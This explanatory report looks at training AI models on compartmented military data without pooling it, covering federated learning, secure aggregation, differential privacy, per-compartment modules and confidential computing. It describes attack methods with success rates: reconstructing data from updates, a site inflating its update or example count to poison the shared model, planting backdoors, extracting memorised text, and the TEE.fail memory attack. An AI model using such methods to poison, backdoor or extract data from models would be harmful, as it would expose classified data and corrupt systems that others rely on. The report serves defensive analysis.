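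| Site | Training examples | Share (*n*ₖ / *n*) | Value of one weight after local training | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyard | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Air base | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Army depot | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Shared model | 10,000 | 1.0 | | 0.36 |

Federated training can work nearly as well as pooling the data. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten oilfield sites that trained a small model to recognize 14 kinds of cyberattack. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights every kind of traffic equally, the federated model scored 0.706, compared with 0.716 for a model trained on all the data in one place and 0.536 for models trained at a single site.

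The three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, ran the clearest public trial of this approach in national security. They built a prototype language model called Chandler, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025). Each laboratory trained the model on its own computers, and the software periodically averaged the three sets of weights. The laboratories first had to put their data into a common format and sign an agreement on how to transfer the weights.

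Si Hammond, a program director at the agency that oversees the laboratories, said the agency would need to keep retraining models on classified data. It is unclear whether the prototype used any classified data, and the laboratories have not published test scores. They are still researching how to stop the model from memorizing their data. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) reports that the Pentagon is exploring federated learning with universities, companies and allies. There is no good public evidence that any armed force relies on federated learning in operations.

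### What an update reveals

An update can expose the data that produced it because it consists of corrections for that data. Suppose a site trains a model to name the vehicle in a picture. For each possible name, the model has a weight called a bias, which makes it more or less inclined to give that name. After one training step, anyone who sees the update can work out the following number for the name "submarine":

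*g* = the average of (*p* − *y*) over all the pictures

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to "submarine" for a picture, and *y* is 1 if the picture shows a submarine and 0 if it doesn't. Since *p* is between 0 and 1, a picture of a submarine adds a negative amount to *g*, and any other picture adds a positive amount. If *g* is negative, the site must have pictures of submarines.

Perifanis and Pavlidis used this pattern to identify all the labels in a batch of five drawings from a single update, but they could reconstruct the drawings only crudely. When they saw only the average of updates from five or ten sites, their estimates of how many drawings had each label were worse than guessing that every label was equally common.

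Text can be easier to recover. In *TIGER* (2026), Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues reconstructed passages from updates to a language model with about 4 billion parameters. The reconstructions shared more than 70 percent of their words with the originals, even after the researchers added modest random noise to the updates. Averaging does not reliably protect text either, since *SOMP* (2026) describes earlier work that exactly reconstructed whole batches from combined updates.

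These attacks work best when an update reflects little data. A laboratory that trains on millions of documents before sending its weights probably reveals much less about any one document. But those weights are a complete model trained on the laboratory's files, so the other laboratories could try to extract memorized text from the model.

### One dishonest site

A site can also send a false update. In the failure-prediction example, suppose an intruder at the Army depot wants the shared weight to be 0.90 instead of 0.36. The depot's update counts for a tenth of the average, so the intruder sends 6.30, which contributes 0.63 and brings the total to 0.90. A server that checks for extreme values would catch this. The intruder could instead send 0.90 and claim that the depot has 90,000 examples, which would make the average about 0.85. The server has no access to the depot's records and can't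 verify that count, so it needs a limit on how much any one site can contribute to the average.

In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, two of the ten sites sent updates that pointed in the wrong direction and were four times the normal size, and the shared model's score fell from 0.706 to 0.091. A force would notice such a failure quickly, but a backdoor is harder to spot. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiment, a backdoor worked 21.9 percent of the time when 30 percent of the sites planted it, and 31.3 percent of the time when half did. The model's accuracy on ordinary drawings hardly changed.

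They then gave the server 1,000 examples known to be clean. The server trained on these to produce its own update, and gave little or no weight to updates that pointed in a different direction. This cut the backdoor's success to 1.8 percent and 4.0 percent. The defense failed when every site was malicious, and it requires pooling at least a small amount of reliable data.

### Hiding updates and checking them

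The server has to read each update to check it for poison, but reading it may reveal the site's data. Secure aggregation, the standard way to hide updates, illustrates this conflict. The three sites in the example agree on random numbers that add up to zero, such as 5, −2 and −3, and each adds one of them to its contribution.

| Site | Real contribution | Random number | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
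| Shipyard | 0.12 | 5 | 5.12 |
| Air base | 0.15 | −2 | −1.85 |
| Army depot | 0.09 | −3 | −2.91 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |

The server computes the correct total without access to any site's individual contribution. But if the intruder at the depot contributes 0.63, the server receives −2.37, which looks no more suspicious than −2.91.

Aljumaily and colleagues tried to get around this with two servers. Each site splits its update into two random-looking halves and sends one to each server. The servers then jointly test whether the update is too large or points too far from an update based on clean data, which reveals only whether the update passes. The table compares this method with ordinary averaging and two defenses that read the updates. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that are most alike, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each weight.

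| Method | Can one server read the updates? | Score without an attack | Score when 2 of 10 sites reverse their updates | Score when 3 of 10 adapt to the defense | Backdoor success with 2 of 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | Yes | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.046 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.597 | 5% |
| Multi-Krum | Yes | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.693 | 40% |
| Two servers, with a limit on update size | No | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.641 | 99% |

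The two-server method stopped crude sabotage without exposing the sites' updates, but it let nearly every backdoor through because the backdoored updates were small and pointed in a normal direction. The test in which 3 of 10 sites adapt to the defense is slightly unfair to the two-server method, because the researchers designed that attack against their own method, not the other two.

An observer who could read a site's updates could name its most distinctive kind of traffic within three guesses 70 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. For a military force, the equivalent might be learning which weapons a base has started to repair. When the updates were split between two servers, one server's half gave the observer no advantage over chance, but the two halves together revealed as much as ordinary updates. The servers would therefore need separate administrators, chosen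 so that the same spy could not recruit or hack both.

The researchers estimate that the two-server method needs 19 to 27 times as much communication as ordinary averaging. Their model had only 2,319 parameters, and they simulated some of the cryptography, so the method's overhead for a large language model is unclear.

Multi-Krum accepted 94 percent of updates from the most typical third of sites but only 41 percent from the most unusual third. This matters to a military because a unit in the Arctic or one facing a new enemy weapon would have unusual data for good reasons, and it might be the unit whose experience the others most need. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks, reports that the related method Krum resists attackers who make small changes over many rounds but fails against a single large change.

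Hiding the updates also doesn't stop the coordinating server from altering the final model before sending it out, as *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) points out. Sites can use cryptography to check that the server averaged the updates correctly, but this still takes a lot of computation for the largest models.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one record from a model or an update. A training method *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *S*,

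P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

P means probability, and δ is a very small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. The privacy budget, ε, sets how strong the protection is. If ε is 0.1, including a particular report can make any result at most about 11 percent more likely, apart from δ, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether the report was included. If ε is 17, the result can become more than 20 million times as likely, which guarantees little protection.

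Developers get this protection by limiting the size of each contribution and adding random noise, but the noise also hides useful patterns. In Aljumaily and colleagues' experiment, the strongest noise, combined with limits on the updates, reduced the score from 0.708 to 0.615, and ε was still about 17, which the researchers don't regard as meaningful privacy. The noise was more useful against poisoning, as their method reduced the backdoor's success from 100 percent to 9 percent.

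The goal of the experiment was to hide whether a whole site took part, which is harder than hiding one record. If a million phones train a model together, a small amount of noise per phone can hide each one, and most of the noise cancels out in the average. Armed forces usually have a few large sites instead. With ten bases, each base has so much influence on the result that the noise needed to hide it can ruin the model.

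Protecting individual records might not protect a secret that appears in many of them. If 500 reports mention the same agent, a privacy-loss limit of 0.1 per report allows a loss of up to 50 across all 500, which is no practical protection. Pooling makes this worse because agencies copy and quote each other's reports. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Permissioned LLMs* that a method based on probabilities cannot replace access control, since a person either has the right to see something or doesn't. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect its 2020 results, but no armed force appears to have published a comparable use for classified training data.

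### One module for each compartment

A developer could avoid mixing secrets by training a separate model for each compartment. But *DOMBA*, a study of access-controlled language models, warns that each model would learn from less data and might be of little use. A compromise is to share one general model and keep each compartment's secrets in a separate module.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *FlexOlmo*, a project led by the Allen Institute for AI. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on public text. Each data owner would receive a copy, freeze its weights and train an additional module on private data. The owners would then hand over their modules and keep the data. A router selects which modules to use for each fragment of text. An administrator can remove a module without retraining the rest.

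The researchers used seven collections, including news, mathematics and computer code, to stand in for private data. On 31 tests, the combined model averaged 52.4 points, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller comparison with four collections, including the public one, the combined model scored 47.8. A model trained on the same four collections pooled together scored 51.5, so keeping the data apart lowered the score by 3.7 points, but the pooled model used about twice as much computing power. With equal computing power, the pooled model was trained on only half as much data and scored 46.3.

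When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on everything else hardly changed. Ordinary weights don't allow this kind of control. If a command found that somebody had poisoned one compartment's files, it could switch off that module and keep the others running.

The researchers also tested whether a module reveals its training text. They gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and let it continue each one ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original.

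| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model that had not seen the mathematics collection | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |
| Ordinary model trained further on the mathematics collection | 1.6% |

The first row shows how often a model can guess the text without having seen it. The module therefore revealed about 60 of the 10,000 documents. That may be acceptable for math problems, but revealing even one document could badly damage a compartment. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for sensitive data, which would bring back the loss of accuracy it causes.

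In later work, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compressed most of FlexOlmo's modules. Their model, *FlexMoRE*, raised the average score slightly, from 45.46 to 47.18, with less than a third of the parameters. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that freezing the shared parts works in the first stage of training but not as well in the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or use tools. It instead let each owner change some shared layers, then averaged them. The averaged layers may contain traces of every owner's data, so removing an owner's module might no longer remove all traces of that owner's data.

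### Choosing modules by access rights

FlexOlmo's router chooses modules by subject, but a military system would also have to check the user's access rights. Jayaraman and colleagues tested this with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. They trained one adapter for each group of files with the same access rules, and the system switched on only the adapters the user was entitled to use. A user without access to a group of files cannot trick the model into revealing them, because the weights trained on them are inactive.

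To audit the system, the researchers asked the same questions with the right adapter and with the wrong one. Accuracy differed by about 50 percentage points on one set of factual questions, and statistical tests identified the active adapter almost perfectly. The protection still depends on a correct list of who may use which adapter. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) notes a similar limit in its own system, which controls which adapter answers but not what the adapter has learned. The access check will not detect a Top Secret file that someone puts in the wrong training set.

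The system becomes much more complicated when users belong to several compartments. Running two adapters at once made the answers worse, and running more than two caused what the researchers call "catastrophic performance degradation." Merging the adapters' weights worked somewhat better for larger groups but still lost accuracy. The best results came from training a new adapter on the combined files for each combination of compartments that users needed. Ten compartments have 1,023 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Most would have no users, but each combined adapter that a force does train is a small pooled model with the same risks as a large one.

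*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) instead uses a secret key to rearrange the model's own weights. The model recalled made-up private facts with the key, and the researchers reported no leakage without it. No armed force has publicly reported using any of these designs for classified compartments.

### Connections that no module learns

Separate modules can also miss facts that depend on more than one compartment. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one adapter on who was married to whom and another on where those spouses lived, then combined the two and asked where a person's spouse lived. The model answered correctly less than 10 percent of the time, although it had learned both facts. Larger models did no better, and prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. The model needed a third adapter trained on the answers themselves.

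In a military version, one compartment might contain data on which ship carries a new missile, while another contains data on where that ship is going. Neither module alone could give the missile's destination, and running both may not produce it either. This is useful protection against the aggregation problem, but it also defeats one of the main reasons to pool data. For a user cleared for both compartments, retrieval would probably work better, because the model could read the two reports together.

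Retrieval helps less when nobody knows what connection to look for. For example, to discover that a type of submarine becomes louder before its engine fails, someone would have to compare thousands of sonar recordings from one compartment with thousands of maintenance records from another. A force could set up a joint training project for that question, with its own short access list, and keep the rest of the data separate.

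### Protected memory

When a force does need to process several owners' data together, confidential computing can limit who sees it. Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a program has to decrypt the data to use it, and an administrator may then be able to read it in the computer's memory. Processors that support confidential computing keep a program's memory encrypted and isolated, so even the operating system and the cloud company's staff should not be able to read it.

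The owners also need to know which program will receive their data. In a process called attestation, the processor calculates a short code from the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that depends on the chip's manufacturer. Each owner compares this code with that of a program it has approved, and releases its decryption key only if the two codes match. Two allies could use this to train a model on both countries' radar data without giving either country's administrators access to the other's recordings.

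Attestation shows that the approved program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the program has a flaw or the trained model memorizes the recordings, secrets can still leak through the normal output. Protected memory also does not stop the program from processing false records.

Researchers have repeatedly broken the isolation. In 2018 an attack called Foreshadow used software alone to read protected memory on Intel processors, and Intel issued fixes. In October 2025 another team described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to watch the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The team used it to recover attestation keys from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one, and data owners would then send it their data.

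TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, which is hard to get in a guarded military data center but easier in a rented building abroad or a vehicle that an enemy might capture. Large cloud companies already sell confidential computing, which usually requires fewer software changes than the other designs. Public evidence of military use is limited, and no armed force appears to have published tests of how well the technology protects classified training.

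### When something fails

Leaving data in place can also help a force keep working during an outage, if the sites can run on their own. If the server that averages updates fails, training stops, but each site can keep using the last model it received. Cryptography tends to make outages more likely, because checking hidden updates requires two working servers, and a protected program may not start if the owners can't complete attestation.

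A force can combine these designs. For example, it can search most records where they are stored and use protected memory for the few projects that need data from several compartments.

| Design | Poisoning | Exfiltration | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated search | A false record can mislead anyone who retrieves it, but its owner can correct it in one place | Owners can limit bulk copying; the catalog and the questions can reveal secrets | Other owners keep answering; the combined view depends on the search service |
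| Federated learning | One site can sabotage the shared model or plant a backdoor | Raw data stay in place, but updates can reveal them | Sites keep the last model they received |
| Federated learning with hidden updates | Harder to detect | Hides each site's update if the servers don't cooperate to read it | More components have to work at once |
| Differential privacy | Noise may weaken a backdoor | Limits what a model reveals about one record, at a cost in accuracy | Little effect |
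| A module for each compartment | An administrator can remove a poisoned module | A stolen module exposes mainly one compartment | Other modules can keep running |
| Confidential computing | No protection against false data | Keeps out administrators, but physical attacks can break it | Adds dependence on attestation |
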